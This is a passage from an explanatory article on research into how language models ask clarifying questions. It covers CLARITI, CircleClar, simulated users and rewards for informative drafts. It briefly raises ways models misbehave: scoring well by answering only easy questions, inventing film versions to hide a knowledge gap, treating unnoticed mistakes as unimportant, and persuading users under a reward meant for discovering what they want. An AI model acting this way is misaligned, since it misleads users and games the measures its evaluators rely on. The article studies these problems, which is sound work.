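The first three are the share of questions that ask for something the report doesn't already say, the share that aren't near-copies of other questions, and the share that the user can answer. The fourth is the average importance of the requested information, based on the Shapley values. A set of questions gets no reward if more than half of it is redundant or repetitive.

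| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 (three more out of 250) while asking 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions concerned the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Its questions were no more likely to be answerable, but because it asked fewer, it asked about two unanswerable questions per task, compared with about three for GPT-5.

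The agent solved only 24.4% of tasks without the score for answerability, barely more than with no questions, and 32% without the score for importance. An assistant that asks good questions its users can't answer may do little better than one that guesses.

The reward doesn't penalise the model simply for asking a question, and it gives no credit for solving the task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out task success because measuring it would mean running the coding agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions in training. CLARITI therefore learns which questions tend to be good, but not whether asking is better than starting work. On one task CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones. The researchers think CLARITI's restraint is probably a side effect of penalising bad questions.

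### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both can ask which film the user means. If it knows neither, asking won't help, because the user can name the film but not the actor. The model should then look up the answer or admit that it doesn't know.

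*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these cases apart without training. The model answers the question ten times, then reads its answers and decides what to do. If the answers agree, it gives that answer. If they differ because they are about different things, such as the football and rugby World Cups, it asks a clarifying question. If they contradict each other about the same thing, it declines to answer.

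The test covered six models and 1,832 questions. Without special instructions, the models asked or declined only about 3% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of two models, excluding the questions they declined.

| Model | No special instructions | Told it could answer, ask or decline | Also shown its ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 69.8% |

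Most of Gemini's improvement came from simply being told that it could ask or decline. Qwen improved only when shown its answers, mainly by declining questions it would have got wrong. Declining those questions is useful, but a model could score well on this measure by answering only the easiest questions.

The ten answers didn't make Gemini better at spotting ambiguity. With instructions alone, 77% of the questions it asked the user to clarify were ambiguous. With the ten answers, 64% were, not far above the 58.5% expected from picking questions at random. Models sometimes treated a gap in their own knowledge as ambiguity in the question. For example, after giving several actors for one role, a model might invent extra versions of the film to explain them, then ask which version the user meant.

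Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use a consistency test called CircleClar to choose between answering and asking. The model lists every answer it can think of. For each one, it rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, then answers the rewritten question several times. It keeps the answer if it reliably gives it again. For example, the rewritten question "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" should produce the answer Sterling Holloway. The model declines to answer if it keeps no answers, gives the answer if it keeps one, and asks for clarification if it keeps two or more.

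In seven of twelve comparisons, CircleClar was the best method for finding the valid answers a model could give, with the clearest gains on smaller models. On requests to search a database, GPT-5.5 did better when the researchers asked it once to list every plausible answer than with CircleClar (52.0 against 48.6 out of 100). CircleClar also did best at choosing between answering, asking and declining, while the method of Baan and colleagues was usually little better than always making the same choice. But Tang and colleagues defined the right choice by how many valid answers the model could give, which is what CircleClar estimates.

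Under their definition, a model that has information about only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking which film the user means, so a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name. Adding "in the 2016 film" would show the user which film the answer refers to, but stating an assumption isn't one of the three choices.

Neither method works well for a birthday speech. Ten drafts may tell ten different stories about the father because the model has no real ones to draw on. These tests would treat that disagreement as ignorance and have the model decline, when it should ask the daughter for a story, since she knows plenty. If all ten drafts instead invent the same story, such as him teaching her to ride a bicycle, the model may treat their agreement as evidence that the story is safe to use.

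### Simulated users who already know

All of these tests give the simulated user the right answer in advance. Zhang's users have the answer they expect, Wu's have a finished article, and CLARITI's have the full bug report. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, gives its simulated user a list of intents and has it answer each question from the list.

This kind of simulated user can always say what tone they want, even when a real person would need to see examples first. A model trained on these users will therefore learn that questions about taste work well, and that drafting reveals nothing it couldn't learn by asking.

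Kim and colleagues built a different simulated user to test this. It starts with a vague wish, such as "includes an animal", and discovers more specific ones, such as "includes a cat", only when the assistant mentions them or shows them in a draft. With these users, CollabLLM did slightly worse at creative writing than the model it was trained from, scoring 37.3 against 38.2 on helping users discover their wishes. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CollabLLM often asking questions that the users couldn't answer yet.

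Simulated users are also easier to work with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that when GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. Simulated users were also more polite and gave more specific information, which the paper calls an "easy mode" for the assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies that found simulated users too predictable and cooperative.

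*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) analysed recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents, and found that 291 of the 491 things they wanted (59%) came up only after something else in the session had happened. Not all of these were discoveries, because the count includes requests that followed the answer to a question. Still, a simulated user who knows everything they want from the first message is a poor model of these people.

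### What a reward for an informative draft would need

A reward like CollabLLM's could already credit a draft for what it prompts the user to reveal, because it scores what happens afterwards. If a draft about bicycles prompts the daughter to mention her father's all-night drive, and the next version is better for it, the first draft gets some of the credit. But a simulated user who knows the right answer would have told the story as soon as the assistant asked for one. The draft then has no advantage, and it takes longer to read. At Wu's rate for documents, a 400-word speech loses about 0.05 points for its length, and a nine-word question loses about 0.001.

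Kim and colleagues come closest to solving this. Their reward is:

$$\text{reward} = \text{wishes discovered} - \min(0.001 \times \text{tokens above } 250,\ 1)$$

A draft earns a point for each new wish it satisfies, and a question earns a point for each one it asks about directly. Even a wrong draft can help. If the user secretly wants a cat and the draft has a dog, there is a 25% chance that the user moves one step closer to realising it. This rewards contrasting drafts, because several different misses tell the user more than one. (For part of the training, the length penalty started at 500 tokens.)

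The best model trained this way scored 45.2 for discovery in creative writing, compared with 39.0 for the same model when it was only instructed to explore. The trained model tended to alternate between offering options and developing one. A model trained only on example conversations had offered options far too often, turn after turn.

In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the one with instructions. If the three groups were equal in size, one more person gave a rating that high to the trained model than to the original. Some participants said the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

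This reward gives one point for any wish, so discovering that the father would hate jokes about his age counts the same as discovering a preference for short paragraphs. Weights like CLARITI's could fix that. The simulated user should also know some facts from the start, such as the guest list, and mention them only if the assistant asks about them or gets them wrong.

The simulated user also needs to miss some mistakes, as the people in Zheng's experiment did. But if its satisfaction sets the reward, the model will learn that unnoticed mistakes don't matter. The final score should therefore come from a judge with a full list of the facts.

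The hardest problem is telling whether a draft helps users discover what they want or persuades them to want something else. Kim's simulated users have fixed wishes, so a draft can't give them new ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, and also that their simulated users never change their minds. They found real reversals in only four of the 75 conversations with people, which they take as support for the second simplification. But people who had simply come to prefer what the first draft showed them wouldn't have reversed either.

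An experiment could test whether a first draft reveals what people want or changes it. Researchers could show half the participants a funny speech first and the other half a tender one, then let everyone revise until they were happy. If the first draft only reveals what people want, both groups should end up with about the same share of funny speeches. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second finish with a funny one, most people's final choice depended on which draft they saw, and a reward meant for discovering preferences would instead reward the model for persuading people.
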